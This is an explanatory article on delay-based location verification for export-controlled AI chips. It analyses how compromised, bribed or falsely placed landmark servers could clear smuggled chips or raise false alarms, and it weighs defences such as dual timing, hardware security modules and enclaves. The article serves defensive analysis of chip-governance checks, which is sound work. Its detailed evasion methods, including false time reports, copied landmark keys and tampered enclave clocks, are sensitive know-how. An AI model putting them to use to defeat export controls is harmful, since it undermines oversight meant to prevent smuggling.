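# Compromised, Coerced and Falsely Placed Landmark Servers in AI Chip Location Verification

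## What does a landmark server do, and what must be true of it?

Delay-based location verification checks roughly where a computer chip is by timing messages between the chip and servers at known places, called landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a landmark quickly must be fairly near it. If the landmark is far enough from a restricted country, a quick answer shows that the chip is not in that country. Researchers first worked on such schemes mostly for cloud storage, where a provider might save money by quietly moving customers' data abroad. The method has since become a leading proposal for tracking the chips that train and run AI models.

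The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got round the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to a policy researcher interviewed in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

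Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing, but it is easy to fake, and the signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Timing gives a location only to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but the speed of light limits how it can be faked. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed whether each available method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspection passed. The report adds that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

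### One check, step by step

The chip under test, called the target, must be installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the method therefore reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Once online, the target opens an encrypted connection to a landmark, and each side proves its identity to the other with a digital certificate before the timed exchange begins.

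The landmark sends the target a random number that it has never sent before and that the target's owner cannot predict. If numbers repeated, the owner could record one reply, leave a cheap machine near the landmark to play it back, and move the real chip elsewhere. If the owner could predict the numbers, they could have the chip prepare its replies before moving it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) sets out both requirements.

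The target signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. Only the holder of that key can compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, so the signature ties the reply to one particular chip. A serial-number sticker gives no such assurance, because it can be put on a replica that cannot sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone to China.

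Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the network traffic for them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated implementation outline that builds on Brass and Aarne's work of the same title, requires that this processor only pass on messages the AI chip has signed. If the processor could produce signatures itself, it could stay behind and answer for the chip after the chip had been moved.

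An owner with a good laboratory may be able to extract the key. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its current protections to resist advanced physical attacks, and they propose identifying a chip instead by its "fingerprint", the small manufacturing differences that show up when it runs a suitable program. In their small test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and any time the target spends computing loosens the distance limit, because the owner might find a way to finish sooner. Finishing just 1% sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km.

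The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, which gives the round-trip time. Because the landmark times both the sending and the receiving, nobody has to trust a clock inside the chip. In the implementation outline, each landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since network congestion lengthens some measurements.

The landmark reports to the back-end, the central service that collects such reports and decides whether a chip passes. The back-end turns the time into a maximum distance. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which gives the formula in the IAPS paper:

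D = T × 200

Here D is the maximum distance in kilometres and T is the one-way time in milliseconds, normally half the round-trip time. This maximum holds even if the outward and return journeys take different times. Each journey must cover at least the distance between the two machines, so a chip d kilometres away needs at least 2d/200 milliseconds for the round trip. Using half the round-trip time to estimate the chip's actual position, however, does assume that both journeys take equally long.

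### What a short time proves, and what a long one does not

Brass and Aarne give an example using real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in central Tokyo has a one-way time of 4.665 ms. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. This limit doesn't rule out North Korea, but they consider it extremely unlikely that a chip there could respond so fast. If the Japanese buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 ms and the maximum distance 4,848 km. A circle with that radius around Osaka covers most of China, so the chip would fail the check and the authorities would have a reason to investigate.

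Neither figure gives the chip's location. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is well under 1,500. Cables bend, equipment adds delay, and internet traffic routes depend more on commercial arrangements between networks than on geography. The IAPS paper gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A short round trip therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a long one proves little about its distance.

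The Osaka calculation is an exclusion test, which only checks whether the target is too close to a landmark to be in a restricted country. The target passes if D is smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. One well-placed landmark can be enough. The test can produce a false clearance, which passes a chip that is in a restricted place, or a false alarm, which flags a chip that is where it should be.

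How hard the test is to pass depends on geography. Brass and Aarne think that Western Europe or South America needs only a few landmarks, and that several dozen might cover the world. The margins are smaller near a restricted border. For example, Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only for a chip whose one-way time was under half a millisecond. Proposals for landmark networks therefore put more landmarks near these borders.

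A more ambitious use of landmarks is to estimate the chip's position. Several landmarks time the same target, and the back-end combines their distances into a point or, more often, a region where the chip probably is. Converting delay to distance at the speed of light in fibre overstates the distance too much for this purpose, so designers use a calibration curve instead. The landmarks produce the curve by timing one another, since the distances between them are already on record. In the implementation outline, the curve is set so that about 95% of those measurements fall below it. This gives tighter circles than the physical limit would, but makes the result depend on how the network usually behaves. The result also depends on more landmarks, both to measure the chip and to produce the curve.

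An owner can easily add delay by holding a reply back or sending it by a long route. In an exclusion test this does not help the owner, because a slower reply only widens the circle, and a reply that misses the cut-off time fails the check. AI Frontiers notes that a chip whose possible location covers half the globe would itself look suspicious. A position estimate is more vulnerable to added delay, because an owner who delays the replies to some landmarks and not to others can shift the estimated region to a different place.

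An owner can remove delay only up to a point, since no reply can reach a landmark sooner than the fastest possible signal allows. The formula's 200 km per millisecond is below that limit, because radio and laser links through air or space approach the vacuum speed of 300. A back-end could use 300 instead and have a bound that nobody can beat, but it would raise many false alarms. The honest Tokyo chip would then get a circle of about 1,400 km, which reaches into north-eastern China, and Brass and Aarne suspect from their own trials with real measurements that honest chips would fail in perhaps more than half of cases. With either figure, an owner can still use relays and private fast lines to remove avoidable delay. This is a weakness of the network and remains even when every landmark is sound.

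### What must hold of every landmark

All of this reasoning is about the signal, but the back-end receives only a landmark's report of it, and no law of physics stops a server from reporting 4 ms when it measured 24 ms. A landmark is also an ordinary machine. Brass and Aarne think off-the-shelf servers would be adequate and tentatively estimate that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up. The implementation outline suggests renting them from cloud companies. The result is meaningful only if four things are true of every landmark it depends on.

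- Its recorded place is true. D is a distance from somewhere, and the back-end draws the circle around whatever coordinates it has on file. Where the operator rents the server, those coordinates may rest on the landlord's word.
- Its clock and its reports are honest. The clock need not show the right time of day, but it must measure short intervals well: an error of one millisecond in the round trip moves the limit by 100 km. The software must then report what the clock measured. Keeping the shortest of 20 times is sensible against congestion, but it also means that a single false low value can decide the result.
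- Its key is secret. The landmark uses a key of its own to prove its identity to the chip and to sign its reports. Anyone with a copy can pose as the landmark from anywhere.
- Its reports reach the back-end unaltered. A signature on each report lets the back-end detect changes made on the way, provided that the key is still secret and that the back-end actually checks.

The four conditions depend on one another. A signature proves which key signed a report but not that the time in it is right, and an accurate clock doesn't help if the server is in the wrong city. A bad landmark reports false times or a false place, or has a key that someone else can use. The cause may be a break-in, a bribe, a government order or a clerical mistake, and all of these can look the same from the back-end.

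The conditions also depend on different people. The company that owns the building knows where the server is, the operator controls its software, and whoever issues the keys could issue a second copy. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen want a certified third party to run both the landmarks and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's system, still in development when Avellar and Grunewald wrote, instead relies on servers that Nvidia runs.

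### Three classes of adversary

How much effort should go into meeting these conditions depends on who might want to break them. An adversary here is anyone who tries to defeat the check, including an otherwise respectable company. Brass and Aarne sort adversaries into three classes, taken from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

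Minimally adversarial actors spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. Brass and Aarne give the example of a US technology company, and they think basic security is enough against it because the threat of punishment provides most of the deterrence. Covertly adversarial actors will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. They include international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments. Openly adversarial actors, such as a rogue state or its intelligence services, spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

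These classes were designed for attacks on chips, but they also apply fairly well to landmarks. A covert adversary needs a result that looks normal, and one that controls a landmark can produce it without tampering with network traffic. It also needs the operator to notice nothing or keep quiet, so logs and surprise audits have some deterrent value. They have almost no deterrent value against an open adversary. For that class, the IAPS paper calls for "provably secure software and/or hardware", a much higher standard than the hardened off-the-shelf servers it proposes for landmarks.

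## What can a dishonest or impersonated landmark make the system believe?

A chip owner who cheats without help from any landmark can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The chip can't sign a random number before receiving it, so it can delay its reply but can't send it early. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), a design for proving where internet servers are, explains that this limit holds only if the landmark doing the timing is honest. A dishonest landmark can report any time, including one much shorter than it measured.

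Earlier research on cheating mostly left out the second case. Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, in *Dude, where's that IP?*, assumed that the attacker could not take over landmarks or run code on them. Their attacker picks a false location and works out, for each landmark, how much farther away it is than the true one. If the extra distance is γ, the attacker holds back the reply by

δ = 2γ / (⅔c)

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, ⅔c is roughly its speed in fibre, and the 2 covers both directions. This works only for landmarks that are closer to the real target than to the false location. For the others the reply would have to arrive sooner, which the attacker has no way to arrange, so the forgery stays imperfect even if the attacker knows everything about the system. It can still be good enough to matter. The IAPS paper takes from this work that added delay can move a position estimate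 by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

An attacker who controls a landmark can also shorten the times it reports, so the distance given by D = T × 200 is only as reliable as the landmark's report.

### False times

The smuggled chip in Shanghai fails the check when the Osaka landmark honestly reports a one-way time of 24.24 ms. If the landmark instead reports 4.665 ms, the correct time for a chip in central Tokyo, that single false report is enough for the back-end to compute the same 933 km limit as for Tokyo and conclude that the chip can't be in China.

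Nothing in the report looks wrong, and both the chip's and the landmark's signatures are genuine. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so light in fibre would need at least 6.8 ms to cover that distance. The reported time is therefore impossible for a chip in Shanghai on an ordinary line, but only someone who already knew the chip was there could notice that.

Honest landmarks elsewhere give only limited help, because a long measured time is compatible with almost any location. An honest landmark in Taipei, for example, would expose the lie only if its circle did not overlap the false circle around Osaka. The two cities are about 1,720 km apart, so the Taipei landmark would have to measure less than about 3.9 ms. The chip is some 690 km from Taipei, so even a perfectly straight fibre would take nearly 3.5 ms, and real routes are rarely that direct.

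Avellar and Grunewald list captured landmarks as a weakness of the method. They suggest a central registry of where each chip should be, as a counter to evasion in general. A registry would not correct a dishonest landmark's report, but it would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need a dishonest landmark whose report could plausibly support the chip's registered location.

The effect on a position estimate depends on how the back-end combines the distances. If it keeps only the region that all the circles share, a falsely short distance distorts the estimate most, because the region has to fit inside the smallest circle. A falsely long distance has little effect, since the other circles still limit the region. Some schemes for cloud storage assign the target to whichever landmark got the fastest reply. Abbas and Aslam (2023), in *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public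 Clouds using Trusted Computing*, point out that a cloud provider can cheat one such scheme by delaying its replies to every landmark but one. A provider colluding with a landmark needn't delay anything, because that landmark can report the shortest time.

According to IAPS, *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who manipulates a third of the landmarks can move the estimated location by about 700 km. The paper describes a system that lets cloud customers check whether a provider keeps backup copies in the agreed place. The customer computes a short integrity tag for each file and sends both to the provider. Later, verifiers at known places, which act as landmarks, challenge the provider to show that it still holds the files, and they measure the network delay. The system uses Intel SGX, a secure enclave technology, to reliably measure how long the computing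 takes. Jiang and colleagues ran a prototype on several commercial clouds.

That is more than enough to matter near a border, since Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul. But IAPS doesn't give the number of landmarks or the size of the false delays, so the figure may not apply to a network for tracking chips. It is also no larger than the shift of up to 1,000 km that IAPS reports for added delay alone, although the two figures come from different systems. Brass and Aarne argue that captured landmarks are more worrying because they may let an attacker forge a location more consistently, without having to cope with congestion and changing routes. The difference is much greater in an exclusion test, where added delay never helps a smuggler but one false report may be all they need.

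### A false recorded place

A landmark can also mislead the back-end even if it times everything correctly. Suppose the back-end's records place a landmark in Osaka, but the server is in Shanghai. A smuggled chip also in Shanghai might answer in 1 ms, and the back-end would draw a circle of only 200 km around Osaka. The smuggled chip would then look safer than the honest one in Tokyo.

The same error produces false alarms. A chip that really is in Osaka would have a one-way time of about 24 ms to its supposedly local landmark, and would fail. A typing mistake or a hosting company that moves a customer's server can cause this error even when the operator is honest.

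Small errors in a landmark's recorded location are usually harmless to an exclusion test. If the record is wrong by 5 km, the circle moves by 5 km, which matters only if the circle's edge is less than 5 km from the restricted border. That might be the case near Gdansk, but between Osaka and Shanghai the error would have to be hundreds of kilometres to matter.

Position estimates tolerate less error, because every error in a landmark's location affects the result. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, three landmarks locate a target in the United States, but when one claims a false location, the standard calculation puts the target in Mexico.

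Research on sensor networks gives a more systematic picture. In these networks small wireless devices work out their own positions from "beacons", which play the part of landmarks. Liu, Ning and Du (2005), in *Attack-Resistant Location Estimation in Sensor Networks*, simulated a sensor at the centre of a square field 30 m across, with nine honest beacons and one that declared a false place. The sensor chose the position that gave the smallest mean square error:

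ς² = (1/m) Σ (δᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here m is the number of beacons, δᵢ is the measured distance to beacon i, and dᵢ is the distance from the estimated position to the beacon's declared position. One false beacon in ten was enough to move the estimate. Both the error and ς² grew as the false beacon's declared position got farther from its true one. Because a larger ς² makes the inconsistency in the measurements easier to see, an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to declare a position close to the true one.

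A landmark that reports a false location can also distort honest landmarks' distance estimates by corrupting their calibration curves. In a common method that Gill and colleagues describe, each landmark plots its delays to the others against distance and draws a straight line just below all the points to show the shortest expected delay at each distance. A landmark that claims to be farther away than it is adds a point with too little delay for its claimed distance, which pulls the line down. The honest landmark then converts every delay into too large a distance. A rule that lets about 5% of the points fall below the line, such as the one in the IAPS implementation outline, would tolerate one such point among many but not a large group of them. An exclusion test that uses the fixed 200 km per millisecond avoids this problem because it doesn't use a calibration curve.

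### A key that someone else can use

Someone who has copied a landmark's key can sign invented reports and send them to the back-end. This has the same effect as false times, but the real landmark keeps working correctly, so its operator could inspect it and find nothing wrong. The evidence would be reports at the back-end that don't appear in the operator's logs.

The copied key's second use is harder to deal with. An attacker can run another server near the smuggled chip and have it carry out the timed exchange in the landmark's name. The chip answers quickly and the second server can report the time truthfully, but the back-end records the exchange as coming from Osaka. The same error would occur if the landmark's recorded location were false, except that here the real server in Osaka still handles honest chips as before, so no sudden run of failures among Japanese customers would reveal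 the attack. A position estimate would also be wrong, placing a small circle around Osaka for a chip that is nowhere near it.

Liu and colleagues warn that signatures are not enough to protect sensor networks, because attackers may forge messages with keys taken from captured devices. In their design, a sensor accepts at most one distance from each beacon's key, so one stolen key can introduce only one false distance. This limit is useful when a position is estimated from many landmarks, but it does little for an exclusion test in which a single landmark can clear a chip.

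Tee and Happel fear that attackers could physically extract keys from chips. A landmark's key faces the same risk from anyone with physical access to the server.

### An impostor without the key

Authentication, in which a machine proves its identity, makes impersonation much harder. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, which sells chip security technology, explains how easy impersonation is without it. He imagines a chip that finds its location by timing replies from three Google servers around the world. The owner puts the chip in a private data centre and sets up machines there that answer at the Google servers' internet addresses. The chip then concludes that it is 5 ms from a Google server, though the real server may be on another continent.

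Best proposes that the chip authenticate the network traffic, using a security processor that can handle the connection itself, and that the check be part of startup. An impostor without the landmark's key would then fail authentication regardless of timing. It could still forward messages between the chip and the real landmark, but the added delay would make the chip look farther away. Replaying recorded replies would also fail if the landmark has to sign a fresh random number from the chip. Liu and colleagues list such replays as a separate attack on beacons because the recorded signature is genuine.

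An impostor can do more harm when the chip determines its own location than when the back-end does so from signed landmark reports. With signed reports, an impostor can deceive the chip but cannot produce a report that the back-end will accept. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that works out its own location and restricts its operation in places subject to export controls. If such a chip did not authenticate landmarks, it would pass its own exclusion test in Shanghai when a box in the same room impersonated one. If it estimated its position from several landmarks, several false servers with suitable delays could shift that estimate to almost anywhere.

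The IAPS implementation outline for chip tracking specifies two-way certificates, but Brass and Aarne's earlier paper leaves open whether authentication should run in one direction or both.

### Who holds the clock

In the basic scheme, only the landmark times the exchange, and the system accepts its measurement without checking it. Sheng and colleagues have both parties sign every message, but the signatures prove only that the exchange took place, not how long it took.

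The chip's protected hardware could also measure the delay. It would send the landmark a random number of its own and sign a statement of how long the landmark's signed reply took to arrive. If the back-end used the larger of the two times, the chip in Shanghai would fail the test even if the Osaka landmark reported 4.665 ms. The landmark's signed reply can't reach Shanghai sooner than the network allows, so the chip would report about 24 ms. To get round this, someone would have to use the landmark's key near the chip.

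The table compares the two arrangements for a chip in Shanghai and a landmark that the back-end lists as being in Osaka. Times are one-way, in milliseconds, and the short ones are illustrative.

| What is wrong | Landmark's time | Chip's time | Only the landmark's clock counts | The larger time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.24 | 24.24 | Chip fails | Chip fails |
| The landmark reports a false time | 4.665 | 24.24 | Chip passes | Chip fails |
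| The landmark is really in Shanghai | 1 | 1 | Chip passes | Chip passes |
| A copy of the landmark's key is in use in Shanghai | 1 | 1 | Chip passes | Chip passes |

A second timer therefore handles one failure well but does nothing about two others. It still seems worth having, because the attacker must then get a key or a whole server close to the chip instead of changing a number in Osaka.

It would also catch a trick that works even if no one can tamper with the landmark's clock. A dishonest operator could give the owner the landmark's random numbers in advance. The chip could sign them in Shanghai, a helper machine near Osaka could send the replies immediately when challenged, and the landmark's clock would correctly record a short time. But the operator can't know the chip's own random number in advance, so the chip's timer would still show the long trip.

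However, the chip's timer sits in the owner's building, where the owner could try to tamper with it. IAPS cautions that accurate timekeeping on the chip brings its own security and technical problems, and suggests relying on the landmark's clock alone if these prove too hard. An owner who managed to run the timer at a fifth of its proper speed could make a 24 ms delay measure as about 5 ms. But if the system uses the larger of the chip's and the landmark's measurements, slowing the timer helps the owner only if a landmark is dishonest too. AI chips would need delay measurement comparable to what already exists for protected parts of ordinary processors. *D-GATE* (2023), for example, includes versions for Intel SGX and AMD SEV.

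Giving the only clock to the target would be worse. Irain, Jorda and Mammeri (2017), in *Landmark-based data location verification in the cloud*, reviewed eight schemes for checking where cloud providers keep data. In one of them, the landmarks only reply, and a program on the provider's computers times the replies. They warn that the provider could make this program send false data, and they recommend running the checks on a machine that belongs to the customer or a trusted third party. Their list of attacks covers dishonest providers but not dishonest landmarks. Anyone who relies on a scheme with one clock has to trust whoever holds it, and the recommendation only moves that trust to someone the customer prefers.

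### Dishonest verifiers at short range

The same problem comes up when a shop's payment terminal checks that a contactless card is beside it. In a relay attack, thieves forward messages between the terminal and a distant card in someone's pocket. Distance-bounding protocols try to stop this by timing the card's replies. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces them to work by Brands and Chaum in 1994 and describes a well-known later version by Hancke and Kuhn. In that version, the device doing the check (the verifier) shares a secret key with the device being checked (the prover). They exchange random numbers, and the verifier then sends a rapid series of one-bit challenges and times the answers. Each answer must arrive within 2d/c + t, where d is the greatest distance allowed, c is the speed of light and t is the time the prover needs to respond.

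In a distance-bounding protocol, the verifier holds the only clock, as a landmark does, and the standard analysis assumes the verifier is honest. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) lists three attacks that researchers traditionally use to judge these protocols. In distance fraud, the prover pretends to be nearer than it is. Mafia fraud is the relay attack. In terrorist fraud, a distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier answer in its place. *Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols* (2010) likewise sorts its cases by whether the prover is honest and where the attacker is.

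A rogue terminal fits none of these cases. If a dishonest shopkeeper works with the thieves, the terminal can falsely report to the bank that a distant card answered in time. The bank is then in the same position as the back-end, because it has only the terminal's report to rely on. Better timing by the terminal would not help, so either the card has to do some timing of its own or the bank needs evidence that the terminal could not have fabricated.

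*File geolocation via anchor timestamping* (2021) takes the second approach for stored files. Its system, GoAT, produces proofs of location that anyone can check, so customers can use it even if some of the verifiers are dishonest. The proofs rely on timestamps from other servers, called anchors. GoAT still requires trust in the anchors, but the party that announces the result doesn't have to supply the timestamps.

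### False alarms against honest owners

A bad landmark can also make an honest owner look like a smuggler. If the Osaka landmark reports 24.24 ms for the chip in Tokyo, the chip fails verification. The landmark could do this to one company's chips and report accurate times for everyone else's.

The owner would find this hard to disprove, because a long time looks the same whether the landmark is dishonest or the owner is holding back the chip's replies. A timer in the chip doesn't solve the problem, because the landmark can actually delay its replies, and the chip will then measure a long time too. Two-sided timing protects against false clearance much better than against false alarms.

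Another landmark within range does help, if the rules let any one short time clear a chip. But the same rule lets one dishonest landmark clear a chip that is actually in Shanghai. Requiring several landmarks to agree makes false clearance harder, but it also makes it easier for any one of them to cause a false alarm.

When the system estimates a chip's position, times that are too short can also hurt an honest owner. A landmark 400 km from a chip might report a time that implies the chip is within 200 km. The chip's true location then lies outside that landmark's circle, and if the other circles don't overlap it, no location fits all the measurements. The back-end may treat this as a sign of tampering by the owner.

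The IAPS implementation outline would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. This is a sensible way to handle congestion, which comes and goes, but a dishonest landmark can give the same false answer every day.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. If investigators visit, the owner loses some time and perhaps some goodwill. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some of its capabilities if the system can't verify its location. A false alarm caused by a landmark could then shut down an honest customer's data centre. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification alone doesn't really add a new way to attack a chip, but the power to disable chips remotely could.

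## How could a landmark be hacked or its operator bribed, and what does hardening prevent?

To make a landmark report false times, or to use its key elsewhere, an attacker must take control of an ordinary server or win over someone who already controls it. Avellar and Grunewald warned of captured landmarks in September 2026 but gave no example, and nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a landmark that checks chips. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because most of these networks exist only as plans. Attacks on other trusted systems are a better guide to the risk.

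### Ways to take control of a landmark

Chips across a whole region have to reach a landmark over the internet, and in the implementation outline from IAPS each owner needs the address of at least one. An attacker therefore knows where to connect and can look for weaknesses. An intruder who gets in can change the program that reports the times so that it reports false ones. If the operator keeps the key as a file on the same machine, the intruder can also copy the key. A covertly adversarial company could afford to hire people for this, and if the operator neglects updates, already published flaws may be all they need. A minimally adversarial company probably wouldn't risk discovery.

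The landmarks in a network will probably all run the same program, so a single flaw or corrupted software update could compromise all of them. That would break the assumption behind every scheme that compares landmarks, which is that they won't all be compromised together. A flaw that nobody else knows about can be very expensive to find or buy, but the attacker pays only once for the whole network. That could make it worthwhile for an openly adversarial state and perhaps for a large smuggling business.

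Someone with physical access to the server may be able to read its key from memory, interfere with its clock or move it to another city. IAPS considers landmarks more exposed within "striking distance" of the adversary, such as servers in China that the Chinese army could reach. Landmarks there would make position estimates more precise, but an exclusion test doesn't need them because it measures from permitted places. Elsewhere, a data centre that rents space to many customers lets in their staff as well as its own technicians. An adversary acting covertly could become a customer or bribe a technician, and one willing to act openly could send agents.

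The hosting company's administrators have an easier way in if the operator rents a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. They control the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, and may be able to use it to copy the landmark's key, adjust its clock or move the whole virtual machine to another building. The operator's passwords would not stop them. A covert adversary might bribe one of these administrators. The hosting company may also have its own motive to tamper, because cloud companies own many AI chips and a landmark could end up on the premises of a company whose chips it checks. Even a minimally adversarial company would have the means to do this, although it would risk its reputation.

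The operator's own staff can change the program, enter false coordinates or issue a second copy of the key without defeating any security, so they can break any of the conditions a landmark must meet. A covert adversary needs only enough money to bribe them, and an open one can also use threats or place its own people in the company. A government may be able to order the operator to cooperate.

### What happened at DigiNotar and AT&T

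DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued the digital certificates that let a web browser confirm it has reached the real site. Browsers accepted its signature much as a back-end accepts a landmark's. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and issued at least 531 false certificates, one of them valid for every Google site. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but kept quiet, and the public learned of it only at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government took over its operations, and by 20 September the company was bankrupt.

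The security company Fox-IT found that DigiNotar's signing servers stood in a very well-protected room, but they were reachable over DigiNotar's internal network, and one weak password gave access to all of them. DigiNotar also kept its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but the intruder did not need to copy the keys because the hardware signed whatever the compromised servers sent it. The browser warning came from Google's Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. A back-end has no comparable list of correct times to check a landmark against.

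Bribery can work without a break-in. Starting in 2012, Muhammad Fahd paid employees at an AT&T call centre in Washington State to unlock phones for use on other networks, and asked them to recruit colleagues. When a new AT&T system made this harder, he had a programmer write malware, which the employees installed on the company's computers. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million, for bribes of a little over $1 million. A court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021. Much of the unlocking looked normal because it went through the accounts of employees whose job was to unlock phones, and a false report from a bribed landmark operator would look normal too.

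The closest case in the chip trade is the alleged fake-server scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe. US prosecutors have charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, and allege that one of the three posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The case did not involve landmarks, but if the charges are true, a landmark operator's controls have to apply to its managers as well as its technicians.

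### Ordinary hardening

A landmark has one small job, so the operator can remove almost everything else from the server. Removing a program also removes its flaws, and the remaining code may be short enough for outside experts to review line by line. This is the main defence against remote intrusion and against a shared flaw. However, the operator can't remove the code that handles encrypted connections, which is complicated and must be reachable from the internet. DigiNotar's experience also suggests keeping the landmark off the operator's office network, so that a stolen staff password isn't enough to reach it.

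The operator can guard against physical access by putting its own machine in a locked cage inside the data centre, with cameras and a sensor that erases the key if someone opens the case. The cage keeps out other customers and makes a technician's visit harder to hide, but it protects much less against the company that owns the building, which controls the doors and quite possibly the cameras. Using a whole physical machine still removes the hypervisor, which is the host's easiest way in.

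A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without ever releasing the key. A company can lock its most important keys in a safe and take them out twice a year, but a landmark has to sign reports all day with nobody present. Its module must therefore accept signing requests from the server, so an intruder who controls the server can get false times signed, just as intruders at DigiNotar got false certificates signed.

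The module is still valuable because it stops an intruder from copying the key and using it near a smuggled chip. A timer inside the chip doesn't prevent this, so the two defences work well together, provided that nobody moves the module.

Under two-person control, no employee can change the program, the key or the recorded coordinates alone. A briber has to find two willing people and trust both to keep quiet. The AT&T case shows that this is possible, since the first recruits can approach their colleagues. The rule also has to cover emergencies and senior managers, and it doesn't bind the hosting company's staff unless the contract requires it.

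### What a secure enclave can prove

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code shielded from the machine's owner. It can also prove to someone elsewhere which code it runs, through a process called remote attestation. The processor computes a short digest of the program as it loads and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The back-end compares this digest with that of the landmark program it has approved, and a changed program fails the comparison.

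The IAPS implementation outline suggests running landmarks in this way. It is probably the best defense against the hosting company's administrators, because it stops them from reading the key or editing the program through the hypervisor. It also restrains the operator's own staff, as long as someone else decides which digests the back-end accepts.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclaves on AMD's server processors, points out that attestation shows what code the processor loaded but not whether that code is correct. If the approved landmark program has a flaw, every landmark running it will still pass attestation.

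Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that the signed report covers the processor model, its internal software and the state of the program at launch. None of these changes when someone moves the machine. If someone moved the Osaka landmark to Shanghai, where it could make smuggled chips pass the location check, it would still produce the same valid attestation.

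Several groups want to add a signed statement of who owns the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by Intel engineers, describes one that ties a particular processor to a named owner. The statement does not give the machine's location, so someone could move a landmark while its statement was still valid. Intel's tool makes such statements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods.

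Rezabek and colleagues rely on the cloud provider to vouch for its own machines, and assume that it would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. That assumption seems reasonable for a large provider facing a covert adversary. It is less convincing if the provider is itself hostile or has to obey a hostile government.

### The enclave's clock and network connection

A landmark's program has to measure time, and the enclave may depend on the host for this. In the first generation of Intel's SGX enclaves, the program had to get the value of the processor's time counter from the host's operating system, so a dishonest host could supply any value. Later SGX enclaves can read the counter directly, but the host can interrupt the program and alter the counter before the program resumes. SGX's function for trusted time has been deprecated since 2020 (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne,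 2025, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*).

In Triad, a published design, several enclaves share the time among themselves and occasionally consult a trusted time server. Researchers built a version with three enclaves and showed that whoever controls one host can distort that enclave's clock by delaying its messages to the time server. Each enclave accepted a later time from another, so a single fast clock also pulled forward the clocks on uncompromised hosts. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair in which enclaves compare clocks but never set their own by another's. The repair is meant to work as long as fewer than half of the hosts are hostile. Landmark networks could easily adopt the same rule, since a landmark needs to measure short intervals and has little use for another landmark's time of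 day.

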